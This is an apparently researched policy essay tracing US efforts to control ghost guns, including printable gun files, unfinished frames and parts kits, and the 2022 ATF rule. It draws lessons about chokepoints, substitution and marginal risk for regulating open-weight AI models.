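# Printable gun files, the regulation of gun parts, and what they suggest for open AI models

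## Guns, design files and open AI models: the terms of the comparison

A ghost gun is a privately made firearm without a serial number. Its maker may assemble it from a kit, machine it from metal or print it on a 3D printer. Printers and computer-controlled mills follow a digital design called a gun file. American authorities have tried to control both the files and the kits and parts. After the company Defense Distributed published files for a printable pistol, the Liberator, in 2013, the authorities tried to keep the files off the internet. In 2022 the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), the federal agency that polices the gun trade, issued a regulation ("the 2022 rule") that brought many kits and unfinished parts under the ordinary law of gun sales.

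Open AI models have since created a similar problem, because developers cannot take back a model once they have published it for anyone to download. If people use such a model to do harm, a government might still be able to control the materials they need. Governments have more than a decade of experience with this approach to guns, but understanding that experience requires some knowledge of gun law and of how police use serial numbers.

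### The one part that counts as a gun

Congress passed the Gun Control Act in 1968, shortly after the assassinations of Robert F. Kennedy and Martin Luther King Jr. According to Justice Neil Gorsuch's opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), legislators had found that criminals could too easily get untraceable guns, often by ordering them through the mail, which avoided state rules on in-person sales. The Act therefore regulates the gun trade by requiring anyone in the business of making, importing or dealing in firearms to have a federal license and keep records of sales. Manufacturers and importers must also put a serial number on each firearm.

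Dealers must also check a private buyer's background before handing over a gun. Under the Brady Act of 1993, they use an FBI system that searches for anything that bars the buyer from owning one. The Congressional Research Service's *Firearms* (2025), a primer for members of Congress, lists nine classes of barred people, including fugitives, people under certain restraining orders, and anyone convicted of a crime punishable by more than a year in prison.

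All of this depends on what counts as a "firearm". The definition in the U.S. Code (2024) covers any weapon that uses an explosive to fire a projectile, or that can readily be converted to do so. It also covers "the frame or receiver of any such weapon", silencers, and destructive devices such as bombs. The frame (on a handgun) or receiver (on a rifle or shotgun) is the part that holds the firing mechanism. A bare frame cannot shoot anything, but it is legally a firearm, and a dealer who sells one on its own must do the same paperwork as for a finished pistol.

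Barrels, triggers, stocks and magazines carry no such duties when a shop sells them separately. Congress chose this deliberately. The Federal Firearms Act of 1938 had counted "any part or parts" of a weapon as a firearm, but in 1965 Senator Thomas Dodd explained that treating each small part as a weapon had been impractical. ATF recounts this history in *Definition of “Frame or Receiver” and Identification of Firearms* (2021), its first draft of the 2022 rule. The 1968 Act replaced "any part or parts" with the frame or receiver, though some exceptions survive, such as silencer parts and devices that turn a semi-automatic gun into a machine gun. The change was sensible because every gun has a frame or receiver, so one mark per gun is enough and small parts such as springs don't need numbers. But it also means that a person who gets a frame without going through a licensed seller can buy most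 of the rest of the gun freely.

One way to do that is to buy an almost finished frame. Companies sold unfinished frames and receivers, often labeled "80 percent", and maintained that these were not yet firearms and so required no license, serial number or background check. The label has no legal meaning, and much of the later litigation is about how finished a part must be before the law applies. The other way is to make the part at home. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds ATF “Ghost Gun” Regulation in Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025) explains that the duty to mark guns falls on licensed businesses. Federal law does not require people who make a gun for their own use to put a serial number on it, so a ghost gun is not necessarily illegal. State law can be stricter. Since 2018, California has required people who build guns at home to apply for a serial number and pass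 a background check.

### What police do with a serial number

A trace begins when police take a gun during an investigation. Officials count such a gun as a recovery. The police send its details to ATF's National Tracing Center, the only facility of its kind in the country, where staff use the gun's markings to identify the manufacturer or importer. According to ATF's *National Tracing Center Fact Sheet* (2025), staff then follow the gun through wholesalers and retailers to the last known retail purchaser.

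The process is roundabout because Congress wanted it that way. The Congressional Research Service notes that spending laws forbid ATF to keep a database of gun buyers. Dealers who close must send their records to the tracing center, but ATF may not make those records searchable by the buyer's name, so its staff search by serial number. The number connects a gun in an evidence locker to a sales slip that may be held by any of thousands of private businesses.

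ATF (2026) reports more than 600,000 trace requests a year and estimates that roughly 75% of them produce a lead that police can use. That estimate is the agency's own, from a leaflet written to defend the tracing center, and a lead falls well short of a solved case. Some of the examples are convincing, though. In July 2022 a gunman killed seven people at an Independence Day parade in Highland Park, Illinois, and left the gun behind. The trace gave police the name of the original buyer, which they had not known, and they arrested him within hours. If a gun has been stolen or privately resold since its first sale, the trace gives police only a first owner to interview.

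Investigators usually cannot begin to trace a gun that has no serial number. The federal government told the U.S. Supreme Court that its efforts to trace the owners of ghost guns had been "almost entirely futile". A missing serial number also suggests that the parts came from a seller who kept no records and ran no background checks.

Missing serial numbers also make the statistics less reliable, so it is harder to tell whether regulation worked. In the final text of its rule *Definition of “Frame or Receiver” and Identification of Firearms* (2022), ATF conceded that its counts of ghost guns were probably far too low. Some police departments see no point in submitting a gun for tracing if it has no serial number. Others enter it under the name of a commercial manufacturer because it looks like that company's gun or contains some of its parts. The count can therefore rise or fall when police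 change how they report guns, even if the number of guns stays the same.

Some critics think the importance of serial numbers in tracing is overstated, a view that the Congressional Research Service records without taking a side. The critics have a point, since criminals also remove the numbers from ordinary guns, often enough that ATF runs a program to identify such weapons. And if police arrest someone carrying the gun, they can learn about the supplier from a trace but little more about the suspect. Serial numbers are most useful when police have a gun but haven't identified the shooter, or when they are trying to find out who is supplying a whole group of offenders.

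### Kits, mills and printers

The easiest route to a ghost gun has been the parts kit, a package that usually includes an unfinished frame or receiver. In Gorsuch's account, kits range from those that lack essential parts and require expertise and unusual equipment to those that contain everything needed for a complete pistol and can be finished in perhaps half an hour with common tools. A buyer of the more complete kind needs no gun file or special machine, and must only add ammunition. *California’s Fight Against the Ghost Gun Crisis* (2024), from the California Office of Gun Violence Prevention, reports that most ghost guns have come from unfinished frames and receivers, sold alone or in kits. Their convenience presumably explains this.

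The second route is machining, in which a computer-controlled mill carves material away. With the right file, the mill can complete an unfinished receiver or make one from scratch. The maker needs the mill, the metal and the remaining parts of the gun. The third route is printing, in which a machine builds the object up in layers. The maker needs a printer, which may be an ordinary consumer model, and the material it prints with. Someone who prints a frame still needs the gun's other parts. According to the California Office of Gun Violence Prevention, some companies sell parts and services specifically for completing printed or milled guns. Guns made by any of the three routes also need ammunition.

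The routes differ most in what they leave for a regulator to control. A kit is a specialized product with one obvious purpose, and a company has to advertise it, take payment and ship it. Mills and printers have many innocent uses. The 2022 rule expressly excludes unformed blocks of metal and liquid polymers, so it doesn't cover the raw material either. As makers move from kits toward printing, they get more of the gun as information, and the physical things they still have to buy are more like ordinary goods.

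### Weights and the problem of copies

An AI model turns an input, such as a question, into an output using a very large set of numbers called weights, which its developer sets by training the model on examples. A 2024 report by NTIA, the US Commerce Department's agency for telecommunications and information policy, describes what changes when a developer publishes the weights. A company that keeps them private lets people use the model through a website or a programming interface, so it can monitor what they do and block their access. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and modify. Users can run it on their own machines, where the developer cannot monitor them. They can also train it further on new data, which takes far less computing power than building a model from scratch and can remove the developer's safeguards.

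The developer cannot undo any of this. A website can stop offering the weights, but people who already have them can pass them on. The French company Mistral released one of its models through BitTorrent, a system in which users pass pieces of a file directly to one another, so no single party controls the distribution. Similarly, a court can order a publisher to take down a gun file, but that does not remove copies already on other people's computers.

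That leaves a government with three things it could try to control. The first is the information. Controlling it works best before publication, so NTIA reasons that limits on the release of weights will do most for models that are not yet public. The second is the physical inputs, which a government can still regulate after the information has spread, as long as the harm requires something material. The third is conduct. A legislature can punish people for what they do with a gun or a model, however they obtained it. Gun law relies heavily on conduct rules, such as the ban on possession by people with serious convictions, but those rules depend on offenders either fearing the law or getting caught. In 2020, when police in San Jose, California, took a ghost gun from a man they had arrested for domestic violence and told him that a court order now barred him from keeping it, he replied that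 he would just build another one.

### Chokepoints, substitution and marginal risk

A physical chokepoint is a material item or service that misuse requires and that comes from few enough suppliers to regulate. When Congress wrote the 1968 Act, the finished frame met both conditions, because every gun needed one and, as the U.S. Supreme Court notes, the equipment to make guns at home was too expensive for most individuals. Printing plastic does not meet the second condition because it is sold so widely. For AI, whether a chokepoint exists depends on the kind of harm. Making a dangerous virus with a model's help may require a company that synthesizes DNA to order, which makes that company a plausible chokepoint. Using a model to write fraudulent emails takes little beyond a computer, although NTIA observes that large models are more likely to run in commercial data centers, whose operators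 a government can find.

Substitution occurs when someone who is blocked from one route to a weapon or capability takes another. The California Office of Gun Violence Prevention, for example, warned in 2024, after the state had cracked down on kits, that the ghost gun market was shifting toward printers and mills. A buyer who can no longer get a kit might also steal a gun, or pay someone with a clean record to buy one. If police recover fewer ghost guns after a new rule, that count alone doesn't show whether fewer offenders are armed or the same number are carrying different guns. The second route usually requires more money, skill or risk, so some people will give up, and a rule can succeed despite some substitution if enough of them do.

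Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do. To assess it, NTIA compares an open model with closed models, with older technology such as search engines, and with the open models already in circulation. The marginal risk of a gun file varies by place. A file for a printable pistol added little for an American who could order a complete kit with no background check, but it might add a lot for someone in a country where guns are scarce.

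Marginal risk depends partly on other rules, which can raise or lower it. Closing off the kit trade makes a gun file more useful to people who used to buy kits. A control on ammunition, which every route to a working gun requires, makes the file less dangerous because the finished gun is useless without it. The marginal risk of an open model likewise depends heavily on whether a proposed physical control covers an input that every route requires or only one of several routes.

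NTIA acknowledges that the test has limits. It warns that the existence of one unsafe model does not make it wise to release another. A series of models, each only slightly more capable than the last, could all pass the test while the total risk rose. The evidence that would justify withholding a model may also arrive only after its release, because most research on what models can do uses models that are already out.

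## 2013 to 2021: the attempt to keep gun files off the internet

Cody Wilson co-founded Defense Distributed in Texas in 2012. According to von Sohsten's *Is Code Protected Speech?*, an article for a University of Richmond law journal, Wilson wanted to use technology to make the government's power to regulate guns irrelevant. The group designed guns and gun parts and gave the files away online. It began with smaller items, including a trigger guard and a rifle magazine, and in May 2013 it released the Liberator, a mostly plastic single-shot pistol.

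*Printing Violence* (2025), a report by Everytown, which campaigns for stricter gun laws, describes the Liberator as a pistol that broke after a few shots and was more of a theoretical threat than a practical one. But the pistol showed that someone with a printer could make a working gun that no licensed business had handled, and it drew extensive news coverage.

### The export theory

On May 8, 2013, days after the release, the State Department sent Defense Distributed a letter telling it to take its files down. The department could not rely on domestic gun law. Americans could legally make these guns for themselves, and nobody doubted that they could share the designs with one another, as Judge Davis (2016) explained in a later appeals ruling, *Defense Distributed v. United States Department of State*. So the department turned to the Arms Export Control Act of 1976, which lets the President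 restrict exports of the "defense articles" on the Munitions List. At the time, the list covered ordinary pistols and rifles and the "technical data" for making them.

The department considered a gun file technical data, and it counted disclosing technical data to a foreigner as an export, even inside the United States. Because foreigners can open any public web page, it also counted posting a file online as an export, so the publisher needed the government's approval first.

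Judge Edith Jones, who dissented from Davis's opinion, pointed out that in nearly forty years of export controls the department had never tried to enforce them against someone for posting files online. The regulations also exempted information in the "public domain", such as anything in a bookshop or public library. The department answered that the exemption protected people who passed on information that was already public, and that anyone publishing information for the first time still needed permission.

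Violations could bring fines of more than a million dollars and up to twenty years in prison. Defense Distributed took the files down and asked the department to rule on whether they needed a license. The regulations call for an answer within 45 days, but the department took nearly two years, and then cleared only some of the files.

By then the files had spread. Jones wrote in dissent that people had downloaded them "hundreds of thousands of times", putting the phrase in quotation marks without saying who counted or over what period. Davis, writing in September 2016, found that all the files the group had published, including those for the Liberator, were still available on third-party sites despite the takedown.

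The restriction had more effect on files that were not yet public. Defense Distributed posted nothing new between the takedown and the 2016 ruling. The files it held back included instructions for a desktop mill, which the group also sold, to turn an unfinished piece of metal into a rifle receiver. The State Department restricted only the files, not exports of the mill or its manual. ATF did almost the reverse in 2022, when it regulated the parts but not the files.

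### The Texas lawsuit

In the spring of 2015, Defense Distributed and a gun-rights group, the Second Amendment Foundation, sued the State Department in federal court in Texas. They argued mainly on free-speech grounds. A rule that requires official permission to publish is a "prior restraint", which American courts have long treated with great suspicion. The plaintiffs asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have let them publish while the case went on.

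The government replied that these files were closer to weapons than to speech, because anyone with a commercial printer could use them to produce a lethal gun "automatically". It warned that plastic guns might get past metal detectors, and that foreigners could use the files to carry out assassinations or to supply terrorist groups and countries under arms embargoes. The trial judge refused the injunction. On September 20, 2016, the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, upheld the refusal by two votes to one.

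The majority ruled without deciding whether a gun file is speech. Davis compared the damage from two possible mistakes. If the court wrongly kept the files offline, Defense Distributed would lose its rights temporarily. If the court wrongly allowed publication, the files would stay online "essentially forever", and the government would gain nothing by winning the case later. The plaintiffs called this absurd, since people could already get the published files elsewhere. Davis answered that the group planned to release many more.

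That answer is better than it first looks, because it is based on the plaintiffs' own factual point but leads to the opposite conclusion, that a restraint matters most for files that are still private. NTIA later reasoned the same way about model weights.

Jones thought the majority had brushed aside a serious free-speech claim. She saw no immediate danger in posting the files, since many of them were already widely available and the world was "awash with small arms". Davis replied that the world was not yet awash with the ability to make untraceable guns without technical skill. They disagreed about marginal risk, and their disagreement depends on which files and which users they had in mind. The court considered predictions about the harm and gave the government's great weight because they concerned national security.

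### The settlement and the states' injunction

The government kept defending its position for another year and a half. In November 2017 the Justice Department urged the Supreme Court not to take the case (Wall, Shumate and colleagues, 2017, *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition*). In April 2018 the government was still telling the Texas court that its ability to keep weapons from foreign enemies was at stake. Later that month it agreed to settle, on terms that gave Defense Distributed nearly everything it wanted.

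Under the agreement Judge Lasnik (2018) described in *State of Washington et al v. United States Department of State*, the State Department would write a permanent rule taking the files off the Munitions List. In the meantime, it would lift the restriction and send the group a letter approving the files for unlimited distribution. The parties signed on June 29, but the public learned of the agreement only on July 10, the day after the comment period on the proposed rule closed.

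The agreement did not explain the reversal. According to von Sohsten, a State Department spokesman later said that the Justice Department had advised settling because the government would probably have lost on free-speech grounds. That prediction is plausible, given how carefully the Fifth Circuit had avoided the free-speech question, but no court ever tested it.

The temporary change took effect on July 27, 2018. Three days later, eight states and the District of Columbia sued in Seattle, and eleven more states soon joined. They relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside agency decisions that skip required steps or lack a reasoned explanation. The states said the State Department had failed to give Congress thirty days' notice or get the Secretary of Defense to agree. They also said the department had never explained why files it had called a national security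 threat in April were acceptable in July.

Lasnik blocked the change on July 31, the day before Defense Distributed planned to put its files back online, and replaced that emergency order with a preliminary injunction on August 27. The government had argued that the states had no stake because export law concerns foreigners, while the states feared crime at home. Lasnik called this argument "so myopic and restrictive as to be unreasonable", since the internet is both domestic and international. He had a point about the practical effect, but it also meant that the states were using an export law to keep files from Americans, who were free to have them under that law. In November 2019 the court ruled that the State Department's decision was unlawful.

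The injunction restored the old export restriction, but it did not affect copies on other sites or stop Defense Distributed from supplying Americans by other means. A court opinion that the company's lawyer attached to an *Unopposed Application for an Extension of Time* (Flores, 2026) describes what happened next. The company had removed the files from its website by July 31, after New Jersey's attorney general threatened legal action. From August to November it took orders online and mailed the files to customers on memory cards and USB drives. It resumed online distribution in 2020, using encrypted transfers and screening out people outside the United States. It also excluded people in New Jersey without a federal firearms license, because that state had made it a crime to give them such files.

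So for much of the time that federal restrictions were supposed to keep the files off the internet, most Americans could get them from the original publisher. This was consistent with the Fifth Circuit's ruling, which had said that publishing only to Americans would be legal. The restriction applied to open posting, so a publisher could avoid it by checking who its customers were.

### The transfer to the Commerce Department

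In January 2020 the government tried again, this time with permanent rules. The State Department removed most non-automatic and semi-automatic guns from the Munitions List, and the Commerce Department took over control of their export. Officials described this as part of a decade-long effort to move less sensitive goods off the list. But Commerce does not normally control published information, and posting something on a public website counts as publishing it. A person could have freed a gun file from export control by posting it online.

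Commerce at first proposed no special treatment for gun files. After members of the public objected, it added a paragraph that keeps certain files under control even when they are online, as Judge Nelson (2021) recounted in *State of Washington v. U.S. Dept. of State*. Twenty-two states and the District of Columbia sued anyway, arguing that the new control was too weak.

On March 6, 2020, three days before the rules were due to take effect, Judge Richard Jones in Seattle blocked the transfer of gun files from State Department to Commerce Department control but let the rest of the rules go ahead. Jones found in the *Order Granting in Part Plaintiff States' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2020) that the agencies had probably broken the law by not letting the public comment on the special paragraph, and that the State Department had again failed to address its own earlier findings about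 the danger. The Commerce control also looked narrower than the one it replaced, because it covered only files posted on the internet in a machine-ready form. The State Department's restriction stayed in force for another fourteen months.

On April 27, 2021, the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, held by two votes to one that courts had no power to review either rule. Congress had barred judicial review of decisions to add items to the Munitions List, and the majority read that bar as also covering decisions to remove them. A separate law exempted Commerce's export decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act. The court lifted the injunction and ordered the lower court to dismiss the case, without deciding whether the transfer was wise or whether the files were protected speech. No federal appeals court examined the speech question in depth until 2026, in the New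 Jersey dispute.

The 2021 court ruling meant that people who wanted to post gun files online no longer needed the State Department's approval, but they now needed the Commerce Department's. The headline of the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. court says 'ghost gun' plans can be posted online* (2021) therefore gave the wrong impression. The Federal Register's *Control of Firearms, Guns, Ammunition and Related Articles* (2021), the official notice of the change, dates the transfer to May 26, 2021, and states that anyone who wants to post a covered file must get a license first.

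### What the Commerce rule still restricts

The rule remained in force in August 2026. Its text, *§ 734.7 Published* in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations), covers software or technology for producing a firearm, frame or receiver. It applies when someone posts the file online in a form "ready for insertion" into a printer, mill or similar machine.

The rule is strict on paper. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce agency that runs export controls, explained how it reads the rule in *FAQs for the Commerce Categories I-III (final rule)* (2021). BIS reviews license applications under a "policy of denial", its toughest standard, reasoning that an open posting reaches every embargoed country at once. The rule also covers design files that ordinary software can convert into machine instructions with little or no extra work, so people can't avoid it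 by posting those instead. Files that were already online are not exempt, and anyone who reposts one needs their own license. Criminal penalties can reach twenty years in prison and $1 million per violation.

The rule does not restrict Americans who make or possess printed guns at home, which BIS says is a matter for domestic law. It covers only files for complete guns, frames and receivers, so it does not apply to files for magazines, which were among the first things Defense Distributed published. It also allows a website to supply files to people in the United States and Canada if the site confirms who and where they are. BIS says that asking visitors to tick a box is not enough and that the publisher must take further steps to check. The rule therefore works mainly as a ban on posting files without screening who downloads them.

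### Removal, deterrence and friction

Defense Distributed argued in Texas that restraint was pointless once the files were everywhere, and it was correct about removal. The government could put pressure on an American publisher with a known address, but in practice it could not reach copies on foreign sites. Three years after the takedown, the Fifth Circuit could not identify any published file that had disappeared.

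The threat of prison and heavy fines evidently did deter Wilson's organization, which had a public profile and wanted to stay in business. Although Wilson had predicted that the technology "will break gun control", the organization took its files down in 2013, stopped posting new ones for at least three years, took files down again in 2018 and later screened its customers. If the policy was meant to delay the release of new designs by the best-known publisher, it succeeded for several years.

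It is much less clear whether that delay reduced the overall supply of designs. In the best count, a 2023 study summarized by Everytown, Stefan Schaufelbühl and colleagues found more than 1,000 different designs in 2,100 places online. New postings fell in 2017 and 2018, rose sharply from 2019 and surged in 2021 and 2022. The fall might reflect deterrence, but it came four years after the State Department's letter, and the count cannot include files that vanished before the researchers looked. The rise began while the department's restriction was still in force, so the restriction did not prevent it.

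The transfer to Commerce probably does not explain the surge of 2021 and 2022. The timing fits, but open posting still required a license. Meanwhile, printers were getting cheaper and easier to use, and designers had moved on to more reliable guns that combined printed parts with metal ones. By then the work no longer depended on one organization. Everytown describes a loose online community that tests and improves designs together. Its members package their files with guides to staying anonymous. A letter from the State Department would not have worked on them as it had on Wilson, because the government would first have had to find out who they were.

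The takedowns probably also made the files somewhat harder to get. After May 2013, a person who wanted the Liberator had to find a copy on another site and trust that nobody had altered it. This would put off a curious beginner more than a determined criminal, and the effect may have been small, since the publicity had made the files widely known. Measuring it would require download figures from before and after the takedowns of 2013 and 2018. The total in Jones's dissent does not allow that comparison, and neither do the more recent figures in Everytown's report, such as one site's own claim of more than 15,000 downloads for a single pistol design. None of these figures measures how many people went on to print a working gun.

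Delay can be useful even if the files eventually get out, because it gives legislators time to act. Lasnik wrote in 2018 that proper notice would have given Congress and the states a chance to pass whatever laws they thought necessary before the federal restriction ended. New Jersey passed its law less than three months after his August injunction.

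## 2013 to 2021: the trade in unfinished frames and parts kits

In May 2013, the month Defense Distributed released the Liberator, a reporter published an account of a "build party" in southern California where guests paid cash for kits and assembled AK-type rifles from them. Nobody asked for identification or ran a background check, and the receivers had no serial numbers because the sellers had left them slightly unfinished. A few weeks later, a young man in Santa Monica killed five people with a rifle that police believed he had built at home from parts, including an unfinished receiver. He had failed a background check when he tried to buy a gun in 2011. The California Office of Gun Violence Prevention describes both events in its history of the ghost gun trade.

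While the State Department was trying to get the files for a fragile plastic pistol off the internet, Americans could already buy unfinished frames and parts kits to make a much more reliable gun. That trade depended on how ATF interpreted the Gun Control Act, not on export law.

### How ATF decided what was unfinished

The Act does not say how close to completion a frame or receiver must be before it counts as one. Manufacturers asked ATF about particular products, and the agency ruled on each. Wintemute, a professor of emergency medicine who studies gun violence, writes in *Ghost guns* (2021) that ATF at first did not count a part as a firearm if its own experts needed more than an hour to finish it. Wintemute dates a change in this test to about 2006. From then on, according to the California Office of Gun Violence Prevention, ATF looked at which machining operations remained rather than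 how quickly a buyer could do them.

The newer test was easier to apply, because a manufacturer can compare a list of operations with a drawing, whereas the time a job takes depends on who does it and with what tools. But companies could also learn from the test exactly how much work to leave undone. One seller advertised a pistol frame as "specifically designed to straddle the line" between a firearm and a home project.

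The test also covered only the part itself. Companies began to supply jigs, which are templates that fit around an unfinished frame and show the buyer where to remove material. A better jig could cut the work from hours to minutes without changing the frame, so the product kept getting easier to finish while its legal status stayed the same. A test based on the effort needed to finish the frame might have covered these products if ATF had counted the tools supplied with them.

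This account of ATF's practice comes from California and Wintemute, critics of the agency who both wanted stricter rules. California sued ATF over its rulings, and the state's report quotes Wintemute, so the two sources are not independent. Still, the sellers' own advertising supports their main point that companies knew the legal threshold and designed products to fall just short of it.

### From rifle receivers to pistol kits

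The early market was for unfinished receivers for AR-type rifles, and sales began to spread around 2009. The California Office of Gun Violence Prevention attributes this spread to buyers trying to get around the state's tougher assault weapon laws. Later, companies began to sell unfinished pistol frames made of polymer, a tough plastic. Many resembled Glock or SIG Sauer pistols whose twenty-year patents had expired.

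The move to pistols probably mattered more for crime than any other change in the trade. Simons, Schildkraut and Caruso (2022) point out in *Privately Made Firearms and Ghost Guns* that handguns are cheaper to make than rifles, easier to hide, and used more often by criminals. The number of companies selling unfinished frames and receivers online more than tripled between January 2015 and May 2020.

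Polymer80 became the dominant brand. Besides frames, it sold a kit called "Buy Build Shoot", which the Supreme Court later used as its main example of a complete kit. Parts kits typically combined an unfinished frame with a slide, a barrel and the internal mechanism. An executive at one kit company described some of its products as "basically a pistol in a box". With a kit, buyers no longer had to work out which parts fitted together or order them from several shops.

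Even if an unfinished frame was not a firearm, a full kit might count as a weapon that someone could readily convert to fire. *The Proliferation of Ghost Guns* (Taniguchi, Hoogesteyn and colleagues, 2021) cites a CNN report that federal agents raided Polymer80 in December 2020 in an investigation centered on its "Buy Build Shoot" kit. So ATF was already treating some complete kits as guns before it wrote the 2022 rule, while the same company's frames were still not regulated as firearms when sold alone.

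The trade was large. Court documents show that a single company sold more than 200,000 kits into California between 2017 and August 2023. Wintemute observed that many shops sold unfinished receivers but relatively few companies made them, and for that reason he thought it was not too late to act. The unfinished receiver was a physical chokepoint because it was essential to this kind of gun and its suppliers were few enough to regulate.

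### What the buyer saved

Early ghost gun products took some expertise to source and assemble, but by 2020 sellers were telling customers they needed almost none. The time required also fell, though estimates vary by product and estimator. Simons and colleagues estimated that finishing an AR-15 receiver took a day's work. One company said it wanted customers to have a usable pistol less than fifteen minutes after opening the mail.

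The guns police described were cruder than the advertising suggested. An officer in Chicago told Taniguchi and colleagues that many of the guns there had misdrilled holes and other obvious errors because people lacked the right tools. A Miami officer said the few that the department had recovered were very poorly put together. A badly finished pistol can still be good enough to threaten or shoot someone at close range.

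Cost was a smaller attraction. Wintemute found unfinished receivers for as little as $50 to $75 each, with discounts for volume, but the buyer also had to pay for the rest of the gun. *Privately made firearm in the US* (Fletcher, Azrael and Miller 2026) found in a national survey from December 2024 that most owners of privately made guns had paid $400 or less for their latest one, which is similar to the price of an inexpensive factory pistol. The economics were better for people making guns to sell. Defense Distributed's desktop mill cost $2,100 and could finish a receiver in about 35 minutes, so it added roughly $42 to the cost of each gun if its owner made fifty.

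A kit, unlike a gun from a shop, could be bought without a background check or a record, and sellers advertised this openly. In 2020 a father in Santa Clarita, California, tested this by ordering a kit online in the name of his 15-year-old daughter, whom a schoolmate had killed with a ghost gun four months earlier. The kit arrived with her name on the label. A man in Chico who was legally barred from having guns told police that kits were made for people "like me".

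The companies' own forecasts suggest how much of the demand depended on the products not being regulated as firearms. One co-founder of a leading seller called background checks a "critical threat" to the business. The other said in court filings that regulating unfinished frames and receivers as firearms would cut revenue by more than half, and perhaps by three-quarters. A company fighting regulation has reason to exaggerate the damage, and some of the loss might have come from hobbyists who disliked paperwork. Even so, it is hard to conclude from those figures that customers were mainly paying for the pleasure of drilling their own frames.

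Not every buyer was avoiding the law. In the survey by Fletcher and colleagues, 45% of owners whose latest privately made gun was more than two years old said they had gone through a background check for it. That group had only 91 people, and some of them will have built guns on ordinary serialized receivers.

California tried to make buyers responsible for getting serial numbers after the sale, but the rule plainly missed most of them. The state began requiring people to apply for the numbers in 2018, and over six years it received applications for 7,784 guns. One company sold more than 25 times as many kits there over roughly the same period. Some kits surely went unbuilt, and some buyers may not have known about the law, since few sellers appear to have mentioned it.

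### What police recovered in four California cities

California police reported three ghost guns in 2013 and nearly 11,000 in 2021, and the first detailed studies came from cities there. The earliest, by Braga and colleagues, covered guns that Oakland police recovered from 2017 to 2021. According to *Ghost guns and crime*, a later paper on two other cities, the researchers found 585 ghost guns, mostly 9 mm semi-automatic pistols. Ghost guns rose from just over 1% of Oakland's recoveries in 2017 to 24% in 2021. The researchers also concluded that violent offenders had come to favor them.

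Hayward, about 17 miles to the south, had a similar rise. Jackson, Rippy and Chaplin (2023) examined criminal cases involving firearms there and found that the share involving ghost guns rose from under 1% in 2015 to nearly 19% in 2021. Firearm assaults in the city rose by 147% over the same period. This does not show that ghost guns caused the violence, because people who wanted guns for other reasons may have chosen the type that was easiest to get.

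A highway and a rail line connect Oakland and Hayward, so their results might reflect one local market. *Ghost guns and crime* tested this using data on 3,147 ghost guns from southern California that police connected with crime in 2020 and 2021, 2,450 from Los Angeles and 697 from San Diego. Of these guns, 92% were handguns, 74% were 9 mm weapons, and 84% had a frame or receiver made by Polymer80.

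Police recovered most of the guns in the two cities because someone had them illegally, not because anyone had fired them. About three-quarters came from weapons offenses, such as carrying without a license or possession by someone with a felony conviction, while 15% came from violent crimes and 10% from drug crimes.

Long guns made up 14% of ghost guns in San Diego and 6% in Los Angeles, and San Diego's were more often linked to drug cases, which the paper connects with smuggling across the Mexican border. The paper also suggests that offenders pick particular calibers for particular crimes, but the evidence is weak. The type most often linked to violence in Los Angeles was a .45 caliber Polymer80 pistol, and that finding is based on five guns out of seventeen.

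### What 24 police agencies reported

Taniguchi and colleagues' study was wider but less systematic. Between February and July 2021, they interviewed commanders, patrol officers and forensic staff at 24 agencies around the country. Twenty-two had come across at least one ghost gun. Nearly all the guns were built from almost complete frames or receivers, and every agency that had recovered a ghost gun named Polymer80 without prompting. Handguns made up between 70% and 100% of each agency's ghost guns.

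No agency was recovering printed guns routinely. The agency with the most experience of them, in Prince George's County, Maryland, had found seven, compared with 339 ghost guns in total. Its staff still considered printing a serious emerging problem, partly because they had also seen printed switches that convert pistols to automatic fire. Police in New York City and San Jose had also encountered a few printed guns. Simons and colleagues report that New York State counted 271 ghost guns for 2020, none of them printed.

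The interviews also suggest that kits were often a way around stricter rules on ordinary guns, and that some of the people who used them would otherwise have stolen a gun or bought one on the street. Washington, D.C., had counted 565 ghost guns by March 2021, while Indianapolis, with a larger population, had counted none. A forensic examiner in Cincinnati, which had recovered three, said "There is no market for them here", because ordinary guns were so easy to get. Several agencies in states with strict laws said they were taking ghost guns mainly from people who could not legally own any gun. Part of the gap in counts may be due to differences in detection, however, since agencies that had seen few ghost guns had also done less to train officers to recognize them.

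Kits had no serial numbers, but the companies that sold them had shipping records that investigators could use to identify buyers. The New York City police worked with prosecutors to subpoena those records, then compared the customers with lists of people barred from having guns. A person who copied a gun file from a foreign website left no such record with an American business.

### How far the police records can be trusted

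Oakland shows how unreliable the totals are. The police department told Taniguchi and colleagues that it had started tracking ghost guns in 2020 and had recovered 43 by June 2021. It told NBC Bay Area that it had recovered 206 in 2020 alone. The researchers who went through the city's records found 585 over five years. One likely reason is that units keep separate lists. Taniguchi and colleagues noticed that staff in separate divisions of the same agency sometimes gave them different figures.

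Police elsewhere recorded ghost guns under other categories. New York City police recorded most of theirs as guns with defaced serial numbers, so a team had to go through case photographs to identify the Polymer80 frames. *Trends and Sources of Crime Guns in California* estimates statewide numbers for 2010 to 2021 by counting guns whose manufacturer police had entered as unknown. This method can include some factory guns and miss ghost guns that police recorded under a brand name. According to the study, part of the recent growth may also reflect enforcement of the state's new serial number law.

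City samples have a different weakness, because police find guns where they search for them. Los Angeles police made nearly four times as many traffic stops as San Diego police, which may help explain why more of the ghost guns in Los Angeles came from weapons offenses. The 24 agencies were mostly large city forces, not a random sample, and Taniguchi and colleagues say nobody should use the agencies' counts to produce a national estimate.

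These problems affect the totals and growth rates much more than the split between bought parts and printed guns. The Los Angeles and San Diego records had no category for printed guns, so any that police recovered would mostly be among those of unknown make. But Polymer80's share alone limits printed guns to about 16% of the total, and the true figure was probably far lower, since the remainder also includes other brands and unmarked parts. Printed guns could have rivaled kits only if police in many different places had missed nearly all of them.

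### Why so few of the guns were printed

Eight years after the Liberator, files for printable guns were freely available, but police were still finding almost no guns made from them. Before the 2022 rule, the great majority of ghost guns that reached American crime scenes were made from parts bought from companies.

Downloaded files may have played a somewhat larger role than the count of printed guns implies, because a gun finished with a downloaded file and a computer-controlled mill looks to the police like any other gun built from an unfinished receiver. Some agencies tried to record whether a maker had used hand tools or a machine, but there are no totals. This is a limited problem for regulation, because a control on unfinished parts would also have reached people who bought a receiver and milled it.

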